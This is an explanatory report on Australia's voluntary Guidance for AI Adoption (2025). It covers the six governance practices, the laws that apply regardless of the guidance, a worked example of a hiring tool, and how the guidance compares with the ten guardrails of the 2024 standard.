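# Australia's Guidance for AI Adoption (October 2025) and its six essential practices

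## What is the Guidance for AI Adoption, and does anyone have to follow it?

The *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025) is the Australian Government's voluntary advice to organisations on governing their use of artificial intelligence. The National AI Centre (NAIC), part of the federal Department of Industry, Science and Resources, published it on 21 October 2025. It sets out six practices: decide who is accountable, understand impacts and plan accordingly, measure and manage risks, share essential information, test and monitor, and maintain human control. These replaced the ten "guardrails" in the Voluntary AI Safety Standard of September 2024.

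No law requires organisations to follow the guidance, and Australia has no general AI statute. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, organisations have to work out their obligations from existing laws on data protection, employment, consumer protection and other areas. The guidance is therefore the nearest thing Australia has to a single official account of what an ordinary business should do about AI.

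### Two versions and a set of templates

The National AI Centre wrote separate versions of the guidance for organisations with different levels of AI experience. Foundations, the shorter version, is ten pages long and suits organisations in the early stages of adopting AI, especially small and medium-sized businesses and not-for-profits. For each practice, it lists a few actions for getting started and a few more for later. The centre says organisations don't have to do everything at once, but it wants them to start on all six practices.

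Implementation practices, the detailed version, is at least five times as long as Foundations. It is for governance professionals and technical experts, and it breaks each practice into numbered clauses, followed by a glossary and a "crosswalk" table that matches the clauses of the 2024 standard to the new ones. The National AI Centre aligned it with international standards, chiefly ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management systems and the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST. According to the centre's *Acknowledgements*, the Gradient Institute, a non-profit research body, developed Foundations and the templates with the centre, and over 160 organisations took part in consultations on the detailed version.

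The guidance also includes a screening tool for deciding how much oversight each use of AI needs, a template for an AI policy, and a template for an AI register, which is an inventory of the organisation's AI systems.

The nickname "AI6" comes from the publicity. Lee Hickin, the centre's executive director, invites viewers to "explore AI6" in the video that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources posted at the launch. The term does not appear in the text of Foundations.

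### Developers, deployers and two kinds of AI

Some clauses of the detailed version are marked DEV, for developers, and some may be marked DEP, for deployers. The National AI Centre defines a developer as an organisation or individual involved in developing AI models, systems and the applications around them. Model developers prepare training data, then train, fine-tune and test a model. System developers combine a model with databases, filters, user interfaces and other tools so that people can use it. A deployer uses an AI system to provide a product or service to customers or within its own business.

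Most Australian businesses that use AI are deployers, which is why the 2024 standard concentrated on them. But one organisation can have several of these roles. Deployers often customise what they buy, and the centre notes that the amount of customisation may affect whether the work counts as deployment or development, but it gives no threshold. A bank that connects a purchased chatbot to its own customer records would have to judge for itself whether the developer clauses apply.

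The other distinction is between narrow and general-purpose AI. A narrow system performs one task. The centre's examples include chess engines, medical diagnostic systems and facial recognition. A general-purpose system, such as a large language model, handles a broad range of tasks, including ones its developers never considered. This makes it much harder to test, because nobody can evaluate every possible use in advance and the developers may not know everything the system can do.

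General-purpose AI and generative AI are different categories. Generative AI produces text, images or other content. ChatGPT is both, but a developer can restrict a generative system to a narrow set of tasks.

Narrow AI can still be risky. One of the centre's examples of a use that may carry higher risk is a large retailer running facial recognition, a type of narrow AI, to spot shoplifters. The purpose and setting matter at least as much as the type of system. The centre wants a separate check for each use, so a business that uses ChatGPT to draft marketing emails and to assess job applications would do two checks.

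### From ethics principles to ai.gov.au

The guidance is the latest in a line of voluntary texts. Australia adopted its AI Ethics Principles in 2019. According to The Global Legal Post, the government issued a discussion paper, "Safe and Responsible AI in Australia", in June 2023 and its interim response on 17 January 2024. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Introduction to the standard* describes developing a voluntary standard with industry as one immediate action that followed. The department published the *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024) on 5 September 2024, the same day as a separate proposal for mandatory guardrails in high-risk settings. Late that year, the centre began work on the next version, which became the guidance of October 2025.

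The old standard's status was unclear for a while. The department left it online under a banner saying that the new guidance "evolves" the standard. *Governance doesn't stand still* (2025), a set of answers for clients from the law firm Allens, more bluntly described the guidance as a text that "updates (and replaces)" the standard.

In May 2026 the government launched ai.gov.au, a website run by the National AI Centre. Lab Online's *AI.gov.au launches to help safe and responsible AI use* (2026) called it a "front door for AI". The six practices moved there under a new label, "Essential AI practices", and the detailed version became "implementation guidance". The edition did not change. The centre kept the date October 2025 on the file, and the file's opening chapters match the original almost word for word.

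By August 2026, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources had stated in a notice that the 2024 standard "is no longer in use" and that the Essential AI Practices had replaced it. Any company policy that still cites the standard therefore contains an outdated reference, but the practical effect is small because the centre carried all of the standard's practices over into the detailed version of the guidance.

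### What the guidance does not do

The guidance creates no legal duty. It sets no penalty for organisations that ignore it, assigns no regulator to check compliance, and offers no certificate to those that comply. The documentation it recommends is for an organisation's own audits and reviews.

*The legal landscape for AI in Australia*, from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes the 2024 standard and its guardrails as voluntary and states that they do "not seek to create new legal obligations". Foundations is a little less clear. It states that organisations that use AI "need to put some essential governance practices in place", which sounds like an order, but the next page allows them to adopt the practices in whatever way fits their context and constraints. The second passage is the better guide to the document's status.

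Some bodies have chosen to follow the guidance voluntarily. The industry department, for example, says its own adoption of AI aligns with the guidance, in a transparency statement collected by ANU Cybernetics. No later law has replaced the guidance. After the government announced standards for data centres and AI training in July 2026, the legal adviser Sibenco wrote that these were not yet a comprehensive framework for all AI developers, deployers or high-risk uses, and that the existing arrangements remained important.

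### The laws that apply regardless

An organisation can ignore the guidance without penalty, but it must still comply with the general law. The detailed version includes a table that lists seven kinds of AI harm and the laws that may apply to each, depending on the facts.

The Australian Consumer Law prohibits misleading and deceptive conduct. The centre says a business may breach this rule if its AI output misleads people, as a deepfake can, or if it makes misleading statements about how well its system performs. It may also do so by misrepresenting when it uses AI or by not disclosing it. The fourth practice, on sharing information, also covers disclosure, so a business that ignores this voluntary advice could in some circumstances break a binding rule. The consumer law also guarantees that services are provided with due care and skill, and an AI "hallucination", a confident but false output,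 may breach that guarantee.

Privacy law covers the data that goes into an AI system and the personal information that comes out of it. Organisations must take reasonable steps to protect personal information, destroy or de-identify what they no longer need, and meet accuracy standards, which can also apply to new personal information that an AI system generates. Since 10 June 2025, people in Australia have also been able to sue over serious invasions of privacy under a statutory tort.

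Discrimination law matters most where AI sorts people. The centre gives the example of a biased recruitment tool that rejects hundreds of qualified candidates before anyone notices. If candidates lose out because of their age, disability, race, sex or another protected attribute, anti-discrimination law may apply, including provisions of the Fair Work Act, the main federal employment statute. Different treatment is not always unlawful, though, and a health system may need to consider a patient's sex to assess risk factors correctly.

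A training video on the National AI Centre's *Essential AI practices* page reminds company directors that section 180 of the Corporations Act requires them personally to act with care and diligence. The video says this includes making sure the company has adequate governance systems for the risks of its AI.

The table has grown with each edition. The 2024 version had six rows and did not mention work health and safety law. The October 2025 version added a row on dealings with others in the AI supply chain, and put work safety in one row. The current version on ai.gov.au, the National AI Centre's *AI and Australian law*, includes work safety law under six of its seven headings, with a warning that businesses cannot shift liability to AI systems. One example is a warehouse where AI monitors workers near machinery and a wrong output leads to someone being crushed. The centre says at the top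 of the page that the list is not comprehensive.

### Automated decisions from 10 December 2026

The October 2025 table also included a rule that had not yet started. Parliament amended the Privacy Act in 2024 to make organisations disclose certain automated decisions, and the new provisions (Australian Privacy Principles 1.7, 1.8 and 1.9) begin on 10 December 2026. That date had not changed at the beginning of December, so the duty is not yet in force as of 5 December 2026.

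HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* sets out three conditions, all of which must hold:

- The organisation has arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something substantially and directly related to making it.
- The decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect a person's rights or interests.
- The program uses personal information about that person.

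An organisation in this position must state in its privacy policy what kinds of personal information the programs use, what kinds of decisions they make alone, and what kinds they substantially contribute to. Software that approves or rejects loans is a clear example. The rule can still apply when a human gives final approval, so an organisation may have to disclose its use of an AI tool that recommends bonuses even if a manager signs off on them.

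The rule covers any computer program, even a spreadsheet with automated formulas, whereas the guidance covers only AI. But the rule requires only a paragraph in a privacy policy about kinds of decisions, while the guidance recommends much more, including explaining outcomes to the people they affect and giving them a way to challenge a decision. The new provisions do not ban any automated system or create a general right to have a human review the result.

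The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) regulates the automated-decision duty. It sought views in May through the *ADM Issues Paper* (2026) and released its guidance on 30 September with the statement *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026). According to the OAIC's *APP Guidelines APP 1 Open and transparent management of personal information* (2025), the provisions apply to every decision from 10 December onwards, even if the organisation set up the program earlier. On 3 December the OAIC (2026) announced its first infringement and compliance notices under new powers. Those notices cannot concern the automated-decision duty, which had not begun, but they show that the OAIC has started using those powers. No equivalent powers exist to enforce the six practices.

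### Can voluntary advice still count in law?

The guidance can probably become binding indirectly, most clearly through contracts. The department included procurement guidance in the 2024 standard so that buyers would hold AI suppliers to the guardrails through their agreements. A customer can do the same with the six practices, and a supplier that signs such a contract and then ignores its terms is in breach, even though the guidance itself is voluntary.

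A company also risks a claim for misleading conduct under Australia's consumer law if it advertises that it follows the government's AI practices but does not.

The guidance might serve as evidence of what reasonable care requires, though this is the least certain possibility. According to the centre's table, an organisation may be negligent if its poor risk management amounts to failing to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm to people to whom it owes a duty of care. A court deciding which steps were reasonable could well look at what the government recommended at the time. Allens already describes the 2025 update as streamlining AI "expectations", and a claimant's lawyer would want to point to those expectations. This is an inference from how negligence works. No statute makes the guidance the measure of care, and following it gives no immunity.

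The detailed version would also be more useful as evidence than Foundations, which leaves so much to each organisation's circumstances that a clear departure from it would be hard to show. The detailed version has numbered clauses on matters such as documenting a risk assessment for each AI system, and it would be much easier to prove that a document is missing.

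## What do the six practices ask an organisation to do?

Under the six practices, an organisation should put named people in charge of its AI, work out who each system could harm, test it, tell people about it, and keep the ability to overrule it or switch it off. Foundations breaks this into 30 short actions. The National AI Centre marks 13 of them "getting started" and leaves the other 17 for later. The detailed version has 74 numbered clauses under the same six headings.

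A hypothetical firm of 60 people buys an AI tool to shortlist job applicants. Such tools are common. Legal researcher Natalie Sheard's *How to protect jobseekers from AI-enabled discrimination* (2025) cites a survey in which 62% of Australian organisations used AI in recruitment moderately or extensively in 2024.

Based on its size, the firm would use Foundations, but the National AI Centre now directs anyone with a high-risk use, even a small firm with one such tool, to the longer, detailed version. The centre gives hiring as an example of higher risk. It also reports that confidence in responsible AI fell in 2025 among organisations with 20 to 99 employees, so firms of this size may find the detailed version difficult.

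### Why each use needs its own check

An organisation does some of this work once, such as writing a policy and setting up a register, but repeats other work, such as testing and risk assessment, for each use of AI.

The National AI Centre lists six attributes that can raise the risk: the system's technical architecture, purpose, context, data and level of autonomy, and how easily people can repurpose it. Several of these change when an organisation uses the same software for a different task. In the earlier ChatGPT example, someone can rewrite a poor marketing email, but an applicant whom the system wrongly marks down may miss out on the job and never learn why.

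The risk of a single use can also change. The centre's example is a chatbot that answers simple questions during business hours while a staff member watches. The same chatbot is riskier if it runs around the clock without supervision and answers harder questions.

### 1. Decide who is accountable

When several teams and suppliers are involved in an AI system, each can assume that someone else is responsible for it. The guidance first asks an organisation to appoint a senior leader to oversee all AI use and to write an AI policy. Later, the organisation should name an accountable person for every system, train those people, define what each supplier is responsible for, and expand the policy into a governance framework. The detailed version adds that accountable people need defined authority, suitable skills and enough resources.

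In the example, the managing director could oversee AI generally while the HR manager answers for the shortlisting tool.

The National AI Centre's *AI policy guide and template* (2025) provides a ready-made policy with six roles and notes that one person may hold several of them in a smaller organisation. That is realistic for an organisation of 60 people, but it can leave the person who checks compliance auditing their own work. *AI policy guide and template* (2026) omits this note, though it still tells organisations to fit the roles to their existing structure.

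The template is also stricter than Foundations. Its sample text requires every system to have an accountable person and to go through a risk assessment before use, while Foundations lists both as later steps. A firm that starts by adopting the template unchanged therefore commits itself to work it might have expected to postpone.

### 2. Understand impacts and plan accordingly

AI can repeat the same mistake quickly and at scale. The centre wants organisations to start with a stakeholder impact assessment, which identifies the people a system may affect and how. They should also create contestability channels, so that people can question a decision and have it corrected. Later, organisations should involve affected people throughout the system's life and look for patterns in their complaints.

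Impact assessment overlaps with the third practice, on risk, but the National AI Centre distinguishes the two. An impact assessment concentrates on affected people and society, while a risk assessment puts more weight on financial, legal and reputational consequences for the organisation, and usually estimates likelihood. An organisation needs both because a hiring tool, for example, could harm applicants without harming the firm that uses it.

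The detailed version adds a written scope for each system, including its limits and foreseeable misuse. It also recommends that staff who handle complaints be able to trigger a remedy, but only "where there is an obligation to do so".

The firm would look at how the hiring tool might treat older applicants, people with disability and other groups. Sheard (2025), in *Algorithm-facilitated discrimination*, interviewed Australian recruiters, careers consultants, and AI experts and developers, and identified six ways these tools can create a risk of discrimination. Some start with the training data. Others depend on the employer, such as how it sets up the tool or whether it makes adjustments for applicants with disability, and a supplier's test of its own model could easily miss these.

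Sheard also notes that applicants struggle to contest results because they usually can't tell that an employer is using AI. A complaints address is little use to them unless the firm also tells them about the tool. Disclosing this is part of the fourth practice.

### 3. Measure and manage risks

On risk, Foundations has only one first step, which is to create a screening process that picks out uses needing extra attention. Later the organisation assesses each use, applies controls that match the risk, and investigates incidents. Under the detailed version, it should also decide in advance how much risk it will accept, consider the consequences of not using the AI system, and reassess the risks after adding controls to see whether the controls worked.

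The National AI Centre's *AI screening tool* (2025) has seven yes-or-no questions, and the current version, *AI screening questions*, keeps all seven. The screening is a quick check before a full risk assessment and does not replace one. The table gives likely answers for two uses of AI.

| What the question covers | Drafting marketing emails with ChatGPT | Shortlisting job applicants |
|---|---|---|
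| Personal, sensitive or confidential information | No, if staff enter none | Yes |
| Direct contact with end users, with freedom to respond and no meaningful oversight | No | Probably not |
| Autonomous action at scale, or difficulty keeping human control | No | Yes, if it rejects people automatically |
| Decisions affecting vulnerable, marginalised or underrepresented people | No | Yes |
| Regulated areas or legal effects on individuals | No | Probably |
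| Harm that is hard to contest, reverse or remedy | No | Yes |
| Multiple purposes, or easy adaptation to new ones | Yes | Yes, if it runs on a general-purpose model |

A single "yes" means the use may need more oversight, and the centre recommends consulting senior leaders or a governance committee before detailed planning or adoption. The tool has no scoring, so the advice is the same for one "yes" as for six. If every answer is "no", the organisation follows its usual procedures.

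This makes the screening rather imprecise. The last question gives systems based on general-purpose language models as an example, so the screening flags the marketing emails along with the hiring tool, even though the centre uses these two examples to show how risks differ. The centre wants screening to stop minor uses from overloading the governance process. It lets organisations adjust the questions, and those that use chatbots for everyday work will probably have to.

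The questions also don't separate risky uses from unacceptable ones. The centre's register template has three possible screening results, "Normal", "Elevated" and "Unacceptable", but no combination of answers produces "Unacceptable", so the organisation has to decide for itself which uses are unacceptable.

### 4. Share essential information

People can't question an AI decision they don't know about. The first steps are to keep an AI register and disclose AI use, especially where it influences decisions or where people could mistake it for a human. Later steps are to explain what each system can and can't do, share information along the supply chain, and explain individual outcomes, giving more detail for more serious outcomes. The detailed version adds that contracts with suppliers should cover the information the organisation needs. Separate advice covers labelling AI-generated content.

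The National AI Centre's *AI systems register template* (2025) has 12 fields, including the system's owner, purpose, data sources, known limitations and foreseeable misuse. It has no field for acceptance criteria or test results, although the detailed version lists both among the things a register should include. The hypothetical firm would need to add them.

According to the National AI Centre's *AI systems register* page, a register should also list AI features inside common software. These are easy to overlook. For example, the firm's existing HR software may already rank applicants.

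To follow this practice, the firm could state in its job advertisements that software helps to shortlist candidates, describe what information the software uses, and explain how to query a result. From 10 December 2026, it may also have to cover the tool in its privacy policy.

### 5. Test and monitor

An AI system that worked well last month may behave differently after further training. This practice has four first steps, more than any other:

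- Ask the supplier for proof of proper testing.
- Test the system before deployment, with its intended use in mind.
- Monitor it afterwards.
- Extend existing data governance and cybersecurity practices to cover it.

Later, the organisation stress-tests the system by trying to break or bypass its controls, and considers independent testing for uses that the screening flagged.

Asking vendors for proof may not yield much. *Invisible Filters* (2025) reports that a 2020 review by Raghavan and colleagues found that vendors of hiring algorithms often made claims about reducing bias without giving any evidence. Sheard adds that vendors usually buy their training data and lack the resources to audit it thoroughly. So the firm has good reason to run its own test.

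Under the detailed version of the guidance, the organisation defines acceptance criteria that reflect the intended use and its risks, tests the system, and checks the supplier's results against those criteria. The accountable person then authorises deployment in writing, with reasons.

Suppose the firm runs the tool on 500 past applications, 250 from each of two groups. The tool shortlists 50 applicants from the first group (20%) and 30 from the second (12%), so applicants in the second group are 60% as likely to make the shortlist (12 ÷ 20 = 0.6).

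The guidance calls for a test and acceptance criteria but sets no pass mark, so whether the tool passes depends on the threshold the firm chooses. The tool would fail at 0.8, the "four-fifths" rule of thumb from US employment testing, but pass at 0.5, and the firm would have followed the guidance with either threshold.

The ratio also needs interpretation, because the centre defines bias as a systematic difference in treatment and unfairness as an unjustified difference. The difference might be justified if, for example, more applicants in the first group held a licence that the job requires. The firm would have to check this before deciding that the tool was unfair.

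Sample size is another problem. With 250 people in each group, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time if the tool were equally likely to shortlist people from either group. With 25 in each group, shortlisting five and three gives the same ratio, but shortlisting one more person from the second group raises it from 0.6 to 0.8. Many firms of 60 people won't have 500 suitable applications, or know which group each applicant belongs to.

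A cheaper check is to submit the same CV under different names. *Invisible Filters* cites research by Wilson and Caliskan, who found that language models screening CVs disadvantaged Black and female-associated names on otherwise identical CVs.

The firm should keep its results in case a rejected applicant brings a discrimination claim under the Fair Work Act. In its response to a parliamentary inquiry into workplace technology, the Australian Government (2026) confirmed that the Act applies whether or not the employer used AI, and that the employer has to prove that it did not act for the alleged reason. A firm that can't explain how its tool chose people would find this difficult to prove.

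### 6. Maintain human control

AI systems learn patterns from data, and their reasoning can be opaque, so they may not interpret an instruction as its author intended. The National AI Centre sets out two first steps for oversight. One is to match oversight to the system's autonomy and the stakes. Automated monitoring may be enough for a minor use, while high-stakes decisions could need mandatory human review. The other is to create points at which a person can pause, override, roll back or shut down the system.

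Later, the organisation trains the people who oversee the AI and makes sure critical work can continue without it. The detailed version adds a plan for retiring systems, which covers when to retire them, who decides, what happens to the data and whom to tell.

The firm would probably have a recruiter review the tool's choices. But in the test above, the tool rejected 420 of 500 applicants, and a recruiter who reads only the 80 shortlisted applications will miss any good candidates among those rejected.

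Human review may also leave some bias in place. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared recruitment with and without AI on a measure of gender fairness, where higher scores are fairer. The AI's recommendations alone scored at most 0.699. When humans oversaw the recommendations, the score rose to 0.791, slightly below the 0.813 for recruiters who searched manually. The firm would benefit from testing the final shortlist as well as the tool's output.

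### The clauses for developers

The hiring firm depends on what its supplier discloses, and clause 4.3.2 of the detailed version covers what that should include. The National AI Centre recommends that developers give deployers technical details, test methods and results, known limitations, and information about data management and security. Developers of general-purpose AI should also share their training data sources and the results of risk assessments, particularly evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Deployers should also report back to developers, for example when they find unexpected bias.

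Two other clauses cover more powerful systems. Under clause 5.3.1, developers of general-purpose AI should conduct safety evaluations that scale with a model's capabilities. Examples include testing whether a model can help with cyberattacks, whether it gives out information that could assist with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and whether users can get around its safeguards. Clause 6.1.3 recommends ways for humans to intervene when systemic risks or new capabilities emerge, such as pausing a system or restricting its access to tools.

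The centre leaves developers to decide how capable a model must be before it needs a given evaluation, and which results should lead to a pause. Most Australian organisations buy their AI, so for them these clauses are mainly useful as a list of questions to ask suppliers.

### What the guidance provides on AI agents

The guidance provides very little on AI agents. The detailed version defines an agent as an automated entity that senses and responds to its environment and acts to achieve goals, which is arguably broad enough to include a thermostat. Foundations recommends risk processes that account for the differences between agentic AI and other systems. The screening tool mentions agents that act across multiple systems or have internet access beyond low-risk, constrained tasks. The developer clauses refer to agent design and to controls on tool access. No clause sets out which actions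 an agent may take alone, or when it needs a person's approval.

The Digital Transformation Agency (2026), which sets technology policy for the federal government, has gone further. In June it announced the *Agentic AI addendum* to its AI technical standard, for government agencies that use AI agents. Authorised staff must be able to monitor an agent in real time, adjust its actions, and pause or stop it. The addendum uses the words "Agencies must", but it doesn't apply to private businesses.

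Businesses can turn to cybersecurity advice instead. Digital Watch's *Joint cybersecurity agencies publish guidance on secure adoption of agentic AI* describes guidance that Australia's cyber security centre wrote with its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Dynamic Business' *Letting AI act for you?* (October 2026) sums up the advice as starting small and widening an agent's access as trust builds. It also reports that small and medium-sized businesses still make little use of agents, so the gap may not have affected many of them yet.

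### How much the wording leaves open

The centre sets no pass mark and leaves many other decisions to the organisation. It says organisations should choose more explainable systems "wherever possible", and developers should share "as much of the following information as possible" while protecting commercially sensitive material. Foundations advises organisations to "consider" independent testing, and several clauses call for "proportionate" or "appropriate" measures.

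There is a reasonable case for leaving out detailed thresholds, because the same text has to suit both a restaurant with a booking chatbot and a bank that uses AI to decide on home loans. A fixed fairness ratio would make little sense for the chatbot, and it could mislead an employer with only 50 applicants. During consultation, most industry stakeholders wanted more streamlined guidance that the centre could tailor to different audiences, particularly smaller businesses. Detailed thresholds would have made that harder and would have needed frequent revision as the technology changed.

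The objection is that the organisation making these choices often gains from lenient ones. A firm that has already paid for a hiring tool has an incentive to decide that 0.6 is good enough. A supplier can call its test results commercially sensitive. The harm falls on rejected applicants, and the centre doesn't recommend telling them which standard the firm chose.

Letting firms choose their own pass mark is easier to defend than leaving open how they choose it. The centre could still have recommended that firms set the mark before seeing the results, explain why they chose it, and disclose it to applicants who ask. The detailed version covers part of this by calling for defined criteria and a written rationale for deployment, but Foundations, the version for small businesses, doesn't mention acceptance criteria.

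## Why did six practices replace ten guardrails, and what changed?

The National AI Centre rewrote the 2024 standard to cover AI developers and to make it easier for small businesses to use. The new guidance keeps nearly all of the old practices but shortens many of them and drops some of the most specific advice on testing.

### The National AI Centre's reasons

The National AI Centre says it condensed the ten guardrails into six practices, removed redundant language, and widened the audience to include developers as well as deployers.

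When the government released the standard, it said an update would cover developers. Even so, the standard lasted only 13 months, which is short for a text that organisations were supposed to build their policies around. The centre says it always intended to revise the standard.

Demand for streamlined guidance during the consultation explains the cut from ten headings to six better than the addition of developers, which meant more material. Professionals whose organisations were further along with AI, however, valued the standard as a benchmark for their own procedures, and the centre wrote a version for each group. The Gradient Institute's *New Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025), an announcement from the non-profit that helped write Foundations, describes the package as focusing on essential practices "rather than adding complexity".

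The old text was demanding for a small firm. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The 10 guardrails* has 116 numbered clauses and says organisations need all ten guardrails to adopt the standard fully. It also uses "must" surprisingly often for a voluntary document.

The centre's other reason is that technology and governance had changed rapidly over the previous year, but it gives no examples. Rapid change is also a better reason to update advice than to shorten it.

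### The survey evidence

The centre also cites the Responsible AI Index, a survey that the research firm Fifth Quadrant runs with the centre's sponsorship. The *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025) surveyed 418 people who make decisions about AI strategy, using an online business panel, between 2 April and 5 May 2025. All worked for organisations with at least 20 employees that were already using AI or introducing it.

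Fifth Quadrant asked organisations about 45 responsible AI practices. It gave each organisation two points for every practice it had implemented and one for every practice it planned to implement, then converted the total to a score out of 100.

The centre reports that 12% of organisations (50) were "leading", meaning they scored at least 70, up from 8% (33) in 2024. A difference this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time if nothing had changed. The next group down shrank from 28% to 23%, and the average score fell from 44 to 43. It's hard to see much overall progress in these numbers.

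The centre's second finding is a "saying-doing" gap, in which 78% of respondents agreed with statements about their ethical performance on AI but only 29% had implemented the relevant practices. The centre credits these figures to the 2025 Index, but they come from the previous year's survey. They appear in Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2024 Executive Summary* (2024), and Western Independent's *AI accountability in business* (2024) reported them that November.

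The error matters because the survey's figures can't show whether the voluntary standard was working. According to Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2024* (2024), fieldwork ended on 22 April 2024, more than four months before the government published the standard.

They are also averages across eight pairs of statements and practices, and some pairs match poorly. For example, Fifth Quadrant compared the share of organisations that said they complied with privacy and security rules to the share that had reported security vulnerabilities. An organisation could comply with the rules and have no vulnerabilities to report.

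The 2025 survey did find a similar gap, but its size depends on which measures are compared. Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025 Executive Summary* (2025) reports that 58% of organisations were highly confident in their human control mechanisms, but only 23% had implemented specific oversight and control measures, a gap of 35 percentage points. In the full results, 37% had mechanisms that let people intervene in critical AI decisions. This measure is closer to the subject of the confidence question, and using it reduces the gap to 21 points.

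Readers can't check the third finding, that confidence fell among organisations with 20 to 99 employees, because Fifth Quadrant's full report doesn't break confidence down by size. The report does show that these organisations scored 40 on average, compared with 47 for those with at least 1,000 employees. Fifth Quadrant concluded that smaller firms needed easier ways to implement the standard.

That conclusion supports the rewrite, but the survey left out businesses with fewer than 20 employees, which probably had the most to gain from a shorter text. The centre started the rewrite in late 2024, months before the fieldwork began, so the 2025 results can't have prompted it, though they may have influenced the final version.

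### Where each guardrail went

The detailed version has 74 clauses, 42 fewer than the standard, and 11 of the 74 apply only to developers. The table shows where the old guardrails mainly ended up. It follows the centre's crosswalk, except where the wording of the clauses shows it is wrong.

| 2024 guardrail | Clauses | Main destination in the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Accountability, governance and training | 21 | Practice 1 (accountability) |
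| 2. Risk management | 12 | Practice 3 (risks), with some impact assessment in practice 2 |
| 3. Data governance, privacy and cybersecurity | 14 | Practice 5 (testing and monitoring) |
| 4. Testing and monitoring | 15 | Practice 5 |
| 5. Human control | 8 | Practices 1 and 5 |
| 6. Informing end users | 12 | Practice 4 (information), with labelling in a separate guide |
| 7. Challenging AI use and outcomes | 5 | Practice 2 (impacts) |
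| 8. Transparency in the supply chain | 5 | Practices 1 and 4 |
| 9. Record keeping | 8 | Mostly practice 4, through the AI register |
| 10. Stakeholders, diversity, inclusion and fairness | 16 | Mostly practice 2 |

Some of the merging removed repetition. Two clauses under guardrail 7 each called for a process for people to raise concerns, challenge the use of AI or ask for a remedy. The centre also merged four clauses on cybersecurity into part of one new clause.

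The crosswalk doesn't match any of guardrail 5's eight clauses to practice 6, "maintain human control", even though guardrail 5 was about human control. This is because the clauses were mostly about assigning a competent person to each system, training people and deciding in advance what to monitor, and the centre moved those subjects to practices 1 and 5.

Practice 6 is largely new. Only one of its eight clauses, a general one about maintaining human oversight throughout a system's life, appears in the crosswalk. The others cover ways to intervene, training for people who oversee or use AI, and retiring systems. The training clause overlaps with guardrail 5, however, so the crosswalk slightly overstates how much is new.

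### Did the centre carry everything over?

The centre says it integrated "all practices" from the standard into the detailed version and refers readers to the crosswalk. But the crosswalk contains too many errors to prove this.

Eight of the old clauses lead only to clause numbers that don't exist, such as 2.3.4, 2.4.2 and 3.5.2. Two more lead to "Documentation and record keeping", a heading that is missing from the introduction. The National AI Centre's copy on ai.gov.au still had these errors in July 2026.

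It is possible to trace the missing entries by comparing the wording:

- **Old clause 4.4.4** leads to the non-existent 2.3.4. It said that people who review feedback should be able to trigger a remedy where there is an obligation to provide one. New clause 2.2.4 says almost the same thing, but leaves out a second sentence, which said that high-impact decisions may warrant direct human oversight.
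- **Old clause 7.1.5** leads to the non-existent 2.4.2. It called for a process to review challenges to the use of AI across the organisation. New clause 2.3.2 repeats this nearly word for word.

In both cases the practice remains and only the reference is wrong. The other six also have recognisable matches, although the match for labelling only refers readers to another guide. The sentence about high-impact decisions is partly preserved, because Foundations still suggests mandatory human review when the stakes are high. The two texts don't show whether the centre meant to cut the sentence from the detailed version.

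The most likely explanation for the errors is that the centre renumbered its clauses late in the drafting and updated only part of the table. At least eight other entries support this explanation, because they make sense only if the sections on training and supply chains swapped places. For example, an organisation that looks up the old clause on training needs will be directed to a new clause about sharing responsibility with suppliers. These mistakes are harder to spot because the clause numbers do exist.

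The two entries that lead to the missing heading are more serious. One old clause called for version control and security for documents, and the new text has no equivalent. The other called for accountable people to review monitoring data and keep logs that an auditor could check. The new text still recommends performance reviews but doesn't mention logs. So the claim that every practice carried over is not quite true.

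### Shorter clauses, weaker advice

A practice can also keep its name but lose most of its content. The clearest example is acceptance criteria, the results a system must achieve before an organisation uses it.

Under the 2024 standard, these criteria were supposed to be "specific, objective and verifiable". Each one had to relate to an identified harm and include a threshold for deciding when the organisation had that harm under control. The organisation was also supposed to record why it chose the criteria and considered them adequate. If a risk assessment raised concerns about fairness, the criteria were supposed to include measures of fairness.

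The new clause doesn't mention thresholds or reasons for choosing the criteria. The old standard would have required the hypothetical hiring firm to justify its choice of fairness ratio, since that choice could determine whether its tool passed or failed.

The advice on audits also became less detailed. The standard said that a system's development team should not lead its audits, and that auditors should have enough independence and expertise. The new audit clause says only to work out whether a system needs regular audits and, if so, to conduct them. A separate clause calls for independent review of test results, but only for general-purpose AI and uses that need extra care.

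Fifth Quadrant's *Most Australian AI has no safety net* calls the new guidance "more prescriptive" than the standard, with more emphasis on reviewing systems once they are in use. The "more prescriptive" description is hard to reconcile with the clauses on testing. The guidance covers more stages of a system's life but is often less specific about what to do at each one.

The centre also removed the boxes of procurement advice that accompanied nine of the ten guardrails, even though people had asked in the consultation for more help with buying AI. The new text covers suppliers in several separate clauses. This may suit a governance specialist, but a small business that buys all its AI has lost the part of the standard written most directly for it.

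### What the centre added

The 2024 standard covered developers to a limited extent, recommending that they tell deployers about a system's limitations, risks and test results. Under the new guidance, developers should also build in ways for people to challenge a system's decisions, give deployers a channel for reporting unexpected behaviour, and test the system's capabilities and limitations before deployment.

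The advice on retiring systems is almost entirely new. The standard mentioned the end of a system's life only briefly, in one of the procurement boxes. The guidance recommends checking which other systems depend on the one being retired, and whether it supports critical infrastructure or an essential service.

The guidance also adds a general clause that organisations should report serious incidents to the relevant regulators or the public within a reasonable time, and it describes reporting near misses as good practice. The standard had covered data breaches, online safety reports and telling suppliers about faults.

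The guidance changes the emphasis of the risk assessment by asking organisations to also consider the consequences of *not* deploying a system. The standard had warned them not to let AI's potential benefits distract them from its harms. The addition is reasonable in principle, since a hospital that rejects a useful diagnostic tool may harm patients. But it gives an organisation that already wants to use a system another argument for going ahead.

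### Labelling AI-generated content

The centre moved advice on labelling AI-generated content out of the main text. The standard had suggested labels and watermarks where stakeholders expected them. It had also pointed readers to the technical specification of C2PA, an industry coalition that sets standards for recording the origin of digital content.

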